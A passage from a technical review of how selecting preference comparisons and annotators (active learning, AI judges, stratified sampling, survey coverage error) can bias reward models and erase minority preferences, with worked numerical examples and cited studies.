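| Annotator only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparison only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random selection) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Selecting both the comparisons and the users who answer them gave the best results, 0.5 to 1.0 points above random selection. Selecting only the comparisons did worse than random selection at both batch sizes. These results are averages over all users, so they could hide a loss for a minority.

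The formula suggests such a loss is possible. All annotators share one set of reward weights and differ only in β, which cannot be negative. For a person who consistently prefers what the majority rejects, the best available estimate of β is zero, the same as for someone who answers at random. Because information depends on β², there would then be no reason for the algorithm to consult that person again.

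Partial dissent has a milder effect. Suppose an annotator chooses the majority's response 90% of the time on four-fifths of the comparisons in a topic and 10% of the time on the rest. This annotator agrees with the majority in 74% of comparisons, which gives a β of 0.48 if the usual gap is 2.2 points. Their labels would seem about half as informative as those from an annotator with a β of 1, so they would get fewer questions, even though the dataset lacks the dissenting answers they could provide.

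Liu and colleagues did not test for this. They found the method stable under errors in β, but their simulated errors only made annotators seem more reliable than they were. Estimating β for groups of annotators also changes who is disadvantaged. Dissenters spread evenly over the 14 groups lower each group's β slightly, but if most of them are in one group, that whole group looks unreliable.

### Looking for missing perspectives

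Van der Meer and colleagues instead choose annotators in order to collect a wider range of answers. Their method first selects an item, then selects one person to label it. They compared choosing that person at random with three other strategies:

- *Label minority* chooses the annotator who has most often given the label that is rarest in the data so far.
- *Semantic diversity* chooses the annotator whose previous items are least like the new one.
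- *Representation diversity* chooses the annotator whose previous items and labels differ most from those of the other available annotators.

The most informative test used DICES, a dataset in which 172 people judged whether a chatbot's responses in 990 conversations were safe. Each conversation has about 73 labels, so the strategies had many people to choose from. The table gives results for TinyBERT, a small language model, with entropy sampling. Majority F1 measures agreement with the majority label. Worst-off F1 is the average F1 for the 10% of annotators whose labels the model predicts least well. The two distances measure how far the predicted mix of labels is from the real one, so lower is better.

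| Who labels each conversation | Majority F1 | Worst-off F1 | Overall distance | Worst-off distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random annotator | 53.2 | 16.7 | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| Label minority | 55.5 | 15.5 | 0.101 | 0.450 |
| Semantic diversity | 63.1 | 18.4 | 0.098 | 0.447 |
| Representation diversity | 58.9 | 16.9 | 0.142 | 0.370 |
| All annotators | 46.2 | 11.7 | 0.110 | 0.427 |
| No selection, full dataset | 59.0 | 12.3 | 0.105 | 0.479 |

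Most of the gain in worst-off F1 came from collecting labels one person at a time. The score was 12.3 with the full dataset and 16.7 when each label came from a random annotator. The best selection strategy added another 1.7 points. The method also used 30% to 38% fewer labels than the full dataset. Representation diversity matched the worst-off annotators' labels much more closely than any other strategy, but it fitted the overall population less well. The averages cover only three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

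Over-sampling dissent can also overstate how much people disagree. Van der Meer and colleagues checked how often the disagreement among the collected labels matched the true level for a conversation. After 10,000 labels, the two matched 27% of the time with random annotators and 32% with representation diversity. Near the end of training, the rate had risen to 64% with random annotators but fallen to 17% with representation diversity, which had collected too many unusual answers.

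The DICES test provides little evidence about choosing items and annotators together. Each round's batch was large enough to include every training conversation, so the rule for selecting conversations hardly mattered. In two other datasets, each item had only three or four labels, which left few annotators to choose from. For tweets about care, one of the moral themes, worst-off F1 was 42.3 with entropy sampling and the label-minority strategy, compared with 37.7 with random annotators. For hate speech comments, worst-off F1 was zero with every method.

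All these experiments replayed existing labels for classification tasks, so nobody has yet shown the same gains for preference comparisons. The worst-off 10% may include careless annotators as well as people with unusual views. The researchers acknowledge that their strategies can be too sensitive to noise and very small minorities.

Gruber and colleagues identify another early method, by Wang and Plank, which trains a model with a separate output for each annotator and uses it to choose items and annotators together. Gruber and colleagues also note that work on choosing annotators usually treats all variation between annotators as genuine, while older work on unreliable annotators treats it all as error.

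### When an AI judge decides what people see

Some pipelines use an AI judge for most comparisons and send only the hard ones to people, much as *AERO* reserves its expensive judge for prompts on which its ensemble disagrees. The AI judge then labels the comparisons that ordinary selection would leave unlabeled, and no person sees them.

Suppose a well-calibrated AI judge sends people every comparison on which it is less than 80% confident and labels the rest itself. If 30% of people prefer the blunt reply, the judge is 70% confident in the warm one, so people answer. If only 10% prefer the blunt reply, the judge is 90% confident and chooses the warm reply every time. A 90/10 split therefore becomes 100/0 in the training data, and the reward model learns a larger gap than the 2.2 points it would have learned from random annotators. The preferences of small minorities are the first to be lost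 from the data, even when the judge predicts the majority perfectly.

The same cut-off hides confident mistakes. If the judge gives a wrong answer 95% probability, the comparison never reaches a person who could correct the answer. *RLTHF* (2025) looks for such mistakes by training a reward model on the AI's labels and asking people about the pairs whose scores suggest a wrong label. This can reveal isolated errors, because they conflict with the labels on similar pairs. It is less likely to reveal a consistent bias, because the reward model will learn the bias too.

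*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) introduces HyPER, a router that learns from comparisons with both human and AI labels to predict which combination of the two will produce the best reward model. Because HyPER does not depend on the judge's confidence, it could learn to send people a kind of question that an AI judge gets confidently wrong. However, its training target is performance on a benchmark with one correct answer per comparison, so it is not trained to treat minority disagreement as a reason to seek human labels.

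An AI judge could instead report the division it expects, such as 90/10, which Gruber and colleagues see as an advantage of language models as annotators. Training on that figure would keep the gap at 2.2 points. The figure would still not show who prefers the blunt reply, and would be only as accurate as the AI's knowledge of the people concerned. Gruber and colleagues argue that a router should decide which person or model to ask, as well as whether to ask a person.

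### Dissent, carelessness and having no opinion

Some apparent minority preferences may not be real. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM where the same person had rated both. In 20% of the pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 large inconsistencies on exactly identical exchanges, the researchers attributed 25 to annotators having no real preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people seemed to have formed on the spot, for example on whether a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model was balanced or evasive.

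Inattention does not fully explain the inconsistencies, since they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. The researchers also could not use demographic, ideological or psychological traits to predict who would be inconsistent. A developer who works hard to collect dissenting answers may therefore collect some that the annotators would not give again.

Other evidence suggests that much disagreement is not just annotation error. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) note in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that disagreement in preference data often arises from vague prompts, response style or refusals to answer, so the remaining cases do not all reflect stable minority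 preferences.

Their main result is that asking the same person twice, or allowing "no preference" as an answer, can help to separate populations that produce the same 90/10 division of anonymous labels:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the warm reply 90% of the time | 18% | 18% | 0% |
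| 90% always choose warm, 10% always choose blunt | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% always choose warm, 20% have no preference and guess | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the first two columns of percentages measures lasting disagreement, while the last column measures the lack of a preference. Neither kind of label is enough, because repeated questions cannot show how many people are guessing, and a "no preference" option cannot distinguish a stable minority from a population whose preferences waver.

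A small check can rule out the extremes. If twenty people answered the same question twice and none changed their answer, the first population in the table would be an unlikely explanation, since it would have only a 2% chance of producing that result. Precise estimates need far more labels. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 anonymous labels for every comparison, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels with a "no preference" option. A developer with one label per comparison would have to combine many comparisons that depend on the same distinction. The method also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, which is doubtful if people remember what they said.

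Asking each annotator the same question more than once would also correct the weakness in dual active learning. A careless annotator and a consistent dissenter can both have a β near zero, but only the careless one will keep changing answers. Discarding people for contradicting themselves, rather than for contradicting the majority, would therefore keep the dissenters.

Annotators who consistently disagree may still have the same preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In the case of the panicking user, the first might always choose the blunt reply and the second the warm one, even if they would want the same reply themselves. To find out whether their preferences differ, the developer would have to make the instructions clearer or ask the annotators why they chose those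 replies.

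## How the chosen comparisons change the fitted reward model

Selection gives some comparisons many labels and others none, but this does not necessarily make the fitted scores wrong. The usual fit needs no correction for the selection rule if each query depends only on answers already in the dataset and the model correctly describes how people answer. This is the best statistical defence of selection, but these conditions do not always hold for reward models.

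### When selection needs no correction

Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, set out the argument for surveys and recommender systems that base each question on earlier answers. The best-fitting scores maximise the probability of the recorded data, which after two rounds of queries is a product of three terms:

P(first answers | first queries, scores) × Q(second queries | first queries and answers) × P(second answers | second queries, scores)

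Q stands for the selection rule. Entropy sampling chooses comparisons using the current model's predictions, which come from the first answers. Once those answers are known, Q does not depend on the true scores, so it multiplies the whole product by a constant and the best-fitting scores stay the same.

For example, suppose 60% of people prefer the first response in each of many comparisons. A developer asks two people about each comparison and asks a third only if the first two disagree. Fitting one probability to all the answers gives 60% in the long run, just as it would with a fixed number of judges. However, calculating a percentage for each comparison and averaging them gives 61.6%, so the defence does not cover every way of summarising the data.

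The defence also requires the developer to keep the answers that guided later queries. Most selection loops keep them, but some pipelines discard labels based on the judge's answer, as Meta did with weak preferences for Llama 3. Suppose 60% of people choose the first response, but only 20% of all people strongly prefer it and 5% strongly prefer the second. If the developer keeps only strong preferences, the first response wins 80% of the remaining labels, and its fitted lead rises from 0.41 to 1.39 points. The chance of keeping a label now depends on the answer, so it does not cancel out.

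Query selection can also distort the reward model when a person's earlier answers determine which pairs they see next. Suppose 90% of people always choose warm replies and 10% always choose blunt ones. The developer shows everyone one pair, then shows a second pair only to those who chose the blunt reply. Every label on the second pair favours bluntness. A model that links each person's answers can infer that the others would have chosen the warm reply, but a pooled reward model is fitted as if everyone preferred the blunt one. The label-minority strategy that van der Meer and colleagues tested carries a similar risk, because it picks annotators by their past answers.

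### The dispute over adaptive market surveys

Market researchers had a similar argument over conjoint analysis, a method for estimating how much buyers value each feature of a product. A popular version, adaptive conjoint analysis, shows each respondent pairs of products that seem nearly equal in value, much as margin sampling does. Respondents rate how strongly they prefer one product to the other, instead of only choosing between them.

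Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, simulated 1,000 respondents with identical tastes and ten features worth 10, 20 and so on up to 100. The estimates were too high, by a larger proportion for minor features. The feature worth 10 was estimated at 11.8, and the one worth 100 at 111.6. Hauser and Toubia attribute this to a "winner's curse". When a pair is chosen because it has the smallest predicted gap, that gap often looks small because of errors in earlier answers, so the next answer tends to show a larger gap than predicted. When they kept the same questions but drew new random errors, the bias disappeared.

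Hauser and Toubia found a different bias when tastes varied. Suppose half of the respondents value a bag's handle at $10 and its logo at $20, and the other half value the handle at $20 and the logo at $10. The first question asks how much more one feature is worth than the other, and the second asks for the value of the cheaper one. Every answer to the second question is $10, although each feature is worth $15 on average. A single regression on everyone's answers estimates both features at $10. Fitting each person separately recovers the $20 values from the first answers and gives the correct averages. In their simulation with varied tastes, pooled estimates were 41% lower than those from a fixed, balanced set of questions.

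Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied by invoking the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood contains all the information in the data about a model's parameters. On this view, an analyst who has the data can ignore how earlier answers shaped later questions. Danaf and colleagues largely agree, and argue that the bias in Hauser and Toubia's simulation arose because Hauser and Toubia left out the preliminary ratings that had guided the choice of questions. They add that estimates can be biased in small samples and still converge on the right values as data accumulate.

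The two sides were partly answering different questions. Hauser and Toubia measured the average error over many repeated surveys, while the reply was about what to conclude from one dataset. The reply also depends on the likelihood describing the respondents correctly, and a single regression for people with different tastes does not do that.

For reward models, the winner's curse is probably a smaller concern than the pooling problem. Hauser and Toubia also tested an adaptive method in which people say only which product they would choose, and found no significant bias compared with fixed questions. The pooling problem applies more directly because a standard reward model fits one set of scores to everybody.

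### One set of scores for people who disagree

Suppose people rank three responses to a prompt as follows:

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% |
| A, C, B | 5% |
| B, C, A | 40% |
| C, A, B | 5% |

In direct comparisons, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time. No Bradley-Terry scores can match all three figures. To match the first two, A must score 0.41 points above B, and B must score 2.20 points above C. A would then lead C by 2.60 points and win 93% of the time, not 55%.

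The fit therefore has to compromise, and the number of labels on each pair determines how. The best-fitting scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, counted over the labelled comparisons. If the model were correct, the same scores would satisfy this condition for any mix of pairs that connects all three responses. Here, the result changes with the mix:

| | People's actual choices | Fit with all pairs labelled equally | Fit without B–C | Fit without A–C |
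|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| B beats C | 90% | 75% | 45% | 90% |
| A beats C | 55% | 70% | 55% | 93% |
| Order of scores | | B, A, C | A, C, B | A, B, C |

With equal labelling, B comes first even though most people prefer A to B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, more generally, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count if a developer draws pairs uniformly at random and collects unlimited labels. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response. Here B's is 65%, A's is 57.5% and C's is 27.5%. The ranking follows from the condition on wins, because a higher score always means more predicted wins when every response meets the same rivals.

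Random selection is therefore not neutral either. B has the best average result, but A would win a majority vote against either rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the Borda order seems clearly wrong. A college admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Mentioning the grant bothers them only a little and helps poorer students a great deal, yet the reward model gives higher scores to answers that omit it. In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be average utility, a subgroup's utility, each person's own utility or some compromise. Without a stated target, there is no single correct order for A and B.

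C's place is easier to judge, because 90% of people prefer B to C.

### Dropping the predictable pair

Suppose the developer starts with a small set of labels split equally among the three pairs, scores the pairs once by entropy, and uses the rest of the budget on the top two. The first fit predicts B–C most confidently, at 75%, so the developer drops that pair. If the new labels greatly outnumber the starting set, or replace it, the fitted reward scores approach those in the column without B–C. C then ranks above B because C loses to A by less than B does. B comes last, although 40% of people rank it first and only 10% rank it last.

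Testing the model on more A–B and A–C comparisons would not reveal the problem, since the model predicts both pairs exactly. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) weights each comparison by the inverse of its estimated chance of being observed. This would not help if B–C had no labels at all, because there would be no B–C comparison to weight.

Without B–C labels, the refitted model gives B a 45% chance of beating C. The pair's entropy is then 0.688, almost the same as A–C's and higher than A–B's 0.673. A rule that keeps rescoring the pool and takes the two highest-entropy pairs would therefore select B–C again, and the new labels would soon put B back above C.

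Rescoring still leaves some errors. A rule that always drops one pair can settle on a pair only if the resulting fit is most confident about that pair. In this example, that is true only of A–C. The scores then rank the options A, B, C, which agrees with the majority on every pair, but they put A's chance of beating C at 93% when it is really 55%. Because the model is so confident about A–C, the rule does not query that pair, and the 45% of people who prefer C to A have almost no effect on the predicted gap.

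### Conflicts between features

A triangle like A, B and C rarely appears in preference data, but the same conflict can arise between prompts that share features, even if all judges agree. Suppose the reward model has one weight for warmth. In 95% of prompts the warm reply should score two points higher than the blunt one, and in the other 5%, which are emergencies, it should score two points lower. If prompts are selected at random, the fitted weight is about 1.7. If a selection rule makes emergencies half of the labels, the weight falls to zero and warmth no longer affects the score on any prompt.

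Over-sampling a rare case can make the reward model less accurate on common cases if the model cannot tell them apart. If the rare case is an emergency, for example, a model with a feature for emergencies could learn both the emergency preference and the usual one, and the extra labels would then be useful. Large networks can represent many such exceptions, but a small reward head on a frozen language model may not be able to.

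Siththaranjan and colleagues demonstrated this dependence on the data mix with a real dataset, in which judges had chosen the more helpful response in one half and the less harmful response in the other. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers:

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
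|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model has no input indicating which of the two questions a judge was answering, so it averages over them. A selection rule that favoured one half would probably move the results towards that half's row, though the experiment did not vary the proportions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer a way to detect such conflicts. Their models predict a range of scores for each response, and the researchers calculate how much of the total variation in scores the visible text explains. In one version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness half of the data and 77% for the harmlessness half, but 53% for the two combined. A developer could treat a drop like this as a warning that a single set of scores does not fit the labels.

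### When the wrong order affects the policy

If the policy can write A, a reward model that wrongly ranks C above B may do no harm. But if the starting model almost never writes A, the penalty for moving away from the starting model leaves the policy choosing mostly between B and C, and the reward model scores C higher even though it is the worse of the two.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse this problem in general. They give each user a separate Bradley-Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1, and a parameter β for how reliably choices follow those utilities. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. If a user would choose the worst possible response over the best one in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6. At that β, with one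 comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34, even with unlimited labels. Standard RLHF has a distortion of at most about 5.5 if the policy is unconstrained and the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently.

With the penalty, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Their proof uses three responses, a, b and c, of which c appears in nearly all comparisons. Take β = 10 and these utilities:

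| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

Almost everyone chooses c over a or b, but c loses to b about 2.5 times in 10,000 comparisons and to a only 2.2 times. If nearly all labels involve c, the reward model therefore ranks b above a, although 73% of people would choose a over b. A policy that can hardly ever write c then moves towards b, which benefits a tiny minority at everyone else's expense and has one five-hundredth of a's average utility.

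Uncertainty sampling would help here. The model's predictions are almost certain for every comparison with c but close to 50% for a against b, so uncertainty sampling would select the neglected pair. In the A–B–C example, however, a single round of uncertainty sampling caused the error.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Selection rules usually choose the two together, so they lose the guarantee of independent sampling. But the theorem shows only that some populations and some ways of choosing pairs lead to arbitrarily bad results, not how any particular rule performs on real data. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models with Bradley-Terry scores and deliberately compares new and highly ranked models more often. They did not measure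 whether the uneven sampling distorts its rankings.

Nash learning is an alternative that looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other allowed policy, rather than fitting a single score. It uses each pair's win rate separately, so extra labels on one pair do not distort another, and its distortion stays within the 2.34 limit however unevenly the developer samples the pairs. In the A–B–C example, it would choose A. But the guarantee requires every pair to have some chance of being labelled, and with a finite budget the possible error grows as the rarest responses become rarer. To choose between B and C, it would need either labels that compare them directly or a model that generalises from other pairs.

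### Near-duplicate responses

The contents of the candidate pool can also change the fit, even if every pair gets the same number of labels. Suppose we add two near-copies of B to a pool of A, B and C. Three of A's four opponents are now versions of B, so A's average win rate rises from 57.5% to 58.75%. Each version of B wins half its comparisons with the other two, so its average falls from 65% to 57.5%. A now ranks first instead of B, although nobody's preferences have changed.

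Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard fit has this weakness and propose a weighted fit that does not. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies split one region, so adding another hardly changes their total weight. If the three versions of B share one weight equal to A's and to C's, B returns to first place.

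The standard and weighted reward models were both tested on descriptions of Paris, with a language model simulating three kinds of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, the standard model scored descriptions about romance highest. After near-copies were added, it scored art highest, while the weighted model's scores hardly changed. The test used one prompt and was designed to show the effect, so it does not indicate how often duplicates matter in practice. The theory also assumes many labels on every pair, whereas a newly generated response usually appears in only one comparison.

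Selection rules affect how many near-copies reach the training data. Rules that score each pair separately tend to select either all of the comparisons between A and the copies of B or none of them, and entropy sampling also favours comparisons between the copies themselves. D-optimal design is less sensitive to copies, for the same reason that its selections did not depend on how common each feature was in the 1,000-pair example.

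## Coverage error in surveys and its counterpart in preference data

A developer who labels part of a candidate pool has the same problem as a pollster who interviews part of a country, because both want to draw conclusions about cases they did not ask about. Survey statisticians separate errors in listing the population, choosing a sample and getting answers from people. Separating them is useful for preference data too, because a better selection rule cannot recover a distinction that the pool never contained or that no annotator would express.

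### Survey terms in the preference pipeline

| Survey term | In a survey | In preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | everyone the survey is about | the judgments the model will face in use |
| Frame | the list from which the pollster samples | the candidate pool |
| Sample | the people the pollster picks | the comparisons the developer labels |
| Respondent | the person who answers | the annotator |

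*Coverage error*, a glossary entry from the University of Michigan, lists several ways a frame can fail to match the target population: it can omit some members, include entries from outside the population, or list a member more than once. A candidate pool can have all of these faults. It may lack messages from distressed users, contain garbled prompts that nobody would send, and include near-copies like the extra versions of response B in the previous section.

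Full coverage requires a complete pool, but *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff*, a chapter on survey error, also requires every member of the population to have a known and positive chance of selection. Comparisons below a top-score cut-off have no chance of selection. The chapter treats nonresponse, when a selected person does not take part, as a separate error. Meta's practice of discarding weak preferences after annotators had given them is closer to nonresponse, because the rule had selected those comparisons but their labels never reached the training data.

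The analogy has limits. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, point out that a survey estimates figures for a population, whereas labels teach a model patterns that it applies to new cases. A reward model may therefore correctly judge a comparison that its training data does not cover if it has learned the same distinction elsewhere. They leave open whether the relevant population is the people who use a model regularly or everyone it affects.

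### The coverage formula

Suppose a developer estimates a reward model's accuracy from comparisons that leave out some part of the target population. If u is the uncovered share, then

bias = u × (covered mean − uncovered mean)

The true mean is (1 − u) × covered mean + u × uncovered mean, and subtracting it from the covered mean gives the formula. If 5% of comparisons are uncovered, and the model is right on 60% of those and 90% of the others, its true accuracy is 88.5%. The developer reports 90%, which is only 1.5 points too high, but the model's error rate is four times as high on the uncovered comparisons as on the rest.

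Real surveys show the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* (2015) used a panel of US adults in which about 18% answered by mail because they could not or would not answer online. Leaving out the mail respondents changed only nine of 406 estimates by five percentage points or more, but among people aged 65 and over it raised the estimated share who used the internet daily from 39% to 74%.

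The omission also reversed the relationship between race and employment. In the web-only sample, Black respondents were slightly more likely than white respondents to have a job (65% against 61%), but in the full sample they were less likely to (54% against 62%). This is the more worrying result for reward models, which learn relationships between features and choices. These differences remained even though Pew Research Center had weighted the web sample to match the adult population on age, education, race and other traits. Giving more weight to older people who are online does not correct for differences between their answers and those of older people who are offline.

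The size of the bias depends on the question. Gaia, Sala and Respi (2025), in *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe*, describe coverage bias as a property of a frame, a target population and a specific statistic, so the same pool can be adequate for one distinction and poor for another. They also cite an argument that people without internet access are becoming fewer but more unlike everyone else, so the bias may not shrink. The same could happen to a candidate pool. If a developer in the example halves the uncovered share to 2.5% by adding the uncovered cases the model handles well, the model's accuracy on the remaining uncovered cases falls to 30% and the bias is still 1.5 points.

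### Distinctions that never enter the pool

Random selection and selection by informativeness draw on the same pool of comparisons, so neither can find a distinction that the pool lacks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the language model almost never writes the faith-based kind, annotators do not get to choose between the two. Labelling every comparison in the pool would not help, and neither would a perfectly representative group of annotators.

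To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three were hand-picked to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3. The main analysis used two scales from research on global values, one running from traditional to secular-rational and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that contained only 41% of the human scores.

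On average, a set of four responses from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably raise these figures. Asking one model to write four responses together that represent diverse values raised them to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

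They then tested what models could learn from different pools of responses. They took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge choose whichever response was closer to a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled responses expressed the value better than their starting model only about half the time, the rate expected by chance. This was true even of PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. With diverse responses from a single model, the win rate rose to about 70–90%.

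The prompts and the judge were the same, so the gain came from the responses in the pool. The experiment shows what a model can learn from a pool when the judge always favours one value, but not how well it would learn from people with mixed preferences. The same AI judge also scored the results.

Selection can still matter when traditional responses are rare in the pool. If every response had the same independent chance of being traditional, a rate of 15% for sets of four would imply a chance of about 4% for each response. About 8% of random pairs would then contain one traditional response and one of another kind. A pool of 200,000 pairs would have about 15,000 of these, which a selection rule could favour or neglect. If traditional responses instead clustered on a few prompts, most prompts would have no such pairs.

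A developer can separate the two kinds of loss by comparing shares. Suppose a distinction matters in 5% of the judgments a model will face, 1% of the pool and 0.2% of the labelled set. The share falls by four-fifths in the pool, and selection cuts what remains by four-fifths. Random selection would raise the labelled share to 1%, but only a different pool could raise it to 5%. The developer can measure the loss in selection from its own records if someone can recognise the distinction. Measuring the loss in the pool takes outside evidence, such as a survey of users.

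Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. PRISM has one annotator per prompt, but in Community Alignment at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree.

### Annotators as respondents

The annotators are also a sample. Eckman and colleagues explain that selection bias arises when the traits that lead people to take up labelling work also affect the labels they give. For example, a keen cyclist may be more willing than others to label photographs of cars in bike lanes, and quicker to see a violation. Among the workers who labelled data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi.

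One remedy is to recruit a wider range of annotators. Another is to train annotators to label more alike, but this would remove distinctions that matter to minorities from the data. Eckman and colleagues note that survey researchers do not want such training because they aim to capture how people differ. The remaining option is to weight the labels. If 10% of users prefer blunt replies but only 2% of annotators do, giving those annotators' labels five times their usual weight would bring their total back to 10%. Weighting cannot correct the gap if no annotator prefers blunt replies.

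Weighting also requires knowing who the annotators are. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. In a keynote, Eckman (2025) said that research is still needed on which population to weight to and how to use the weights in training.

Selection can also affect the answers, because it determines the order in which annotators see comparisons. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators were less likely to flag a tweet as hateful or offensive the later it appeared. Label collectors can randomise the order so that this drift does not affect one kind of item more than another, but active learning needs to choose the order. If a selection rule leaves one kind of comparison until late, a change in the annotators' behaviour could look like a real difference in their preferences.

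### Neyman allocation and small groups

Even when every group has a chance of selection, an efficient design can give a small group very few labels. In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed sample among strata, groups that a survey samples separately, to estimate the overall mean as precisely as possible. If stratum h has N_h members and a standard deviation of S_h, its share of the sample is

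N_h S_h / (sum of N × S over all strata)

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people choose the first response. One stratum holds 5% of the pool and has a standard deviation of 0.3, which corresponds to a 90/10 split. The rest has a standard deviation of 0.5, which corresponds to an even split. The small stratum's share is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.475), or 3.1%. The table compares this with other ways of dividing 1,000 labels:

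| Allocation | Labels for small group | Standard error, small group | Standard error, rest | Standard error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 31 | 5.4 points | 1.6 points | 1.55 points |
| Proportional to size | 50 | 4.2 points | 1.6 points | 1.56 points |
| 100 labels for small group | 100 | 3.0 points | 1.7 points | 1.59 points |
| Equal precision | 265 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points | 1.75 points |

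Neyman allocation gives the small group 19 fewer labels than proportional sampling does, which raises the standard error of that group's estimate by 27%. The overall estimate improves by less than 0.01 points. Giving the group 100 labels would make its estimate much more precise and the overall estimate only 0.04 points less precise.

Neyman's formula works as he intended, but a developer may need something else. Keto and Pahkinen, in *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, contrast it with Bankier allocation, which optimises the estimates for separate areas on average. Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, observe that general-purpose surveys often fail to give precise enough figures for subpopulations.

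Like uncertainty sampling, Neyman allocation gives fewer labels to cases with predictable answers. But it picks at random within each stratum, so every case in a stratum that gets labels has a chance of being chosen. The developer has to estimate the standard deviations first, however. If ten early labels from the 90/10 stratum all agree, which happens 35% of the time, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula gives that stratum no more labels. A confident mistake under uncertainty sampling has much the same effect.

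### Weighting by inclusion probability

A developer who knows each comparison's inclusion probability, π, can avoid bias from unequal sampling. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides each labelled value by its π, adds up the results and divides the total by the size of the pool. A comparison with a π of 0.5 enters the sample half the time and counts twice when it does, so on average it counts once.

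Consider a pool of 10,000 comparisons in which a reward model is right on 60% of 500 rare cases and 90% of the other 9,500. The developer samples half of the rare cases and a tenth of the others:

| | Labelled | Model correct | Weight (1/π) | Weighted correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cases | 250 | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Others | 950 | 855 | 10 | 8,550 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,005 | | 8,850 |

The raw accuracy is 1,005 out of 1,200, or 83.8%, which is too low because the sample has too many rare cases. Weighting corrects this to 8,850 out of 10,000, or 88.5%. The developer also gets a more precise estimate for the rare cases than random selection would, since 1,200 random labels would include only about 60 of them.

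In training, the developer can multiply each comparison's loss by 1/π in the same way. In the earlier example of over-sampled emergencies, this would raise the fitted weight on warmth from zero to about 1.7, its value under random selection, but the model would still be wrong about emergencies. Inverse-probability weights restore the pool's mix of cases, so if training on that mix leads a model to neglect rare cases, the weighted model will neglect them too.

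### Importance weights in active learning

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, apply this idea to items that arrive one at a time. For each item, the algorithm calculates a probability p, requests a label with that probability and weights any label it receives by 1/p. They prove that if p never falls below some fixed positive minimum, the learner eventually finds the best classifier available, whatever the data. Dasgupta's four-group learner lacked this guarantee when it always queried the point nearest its cut-off.

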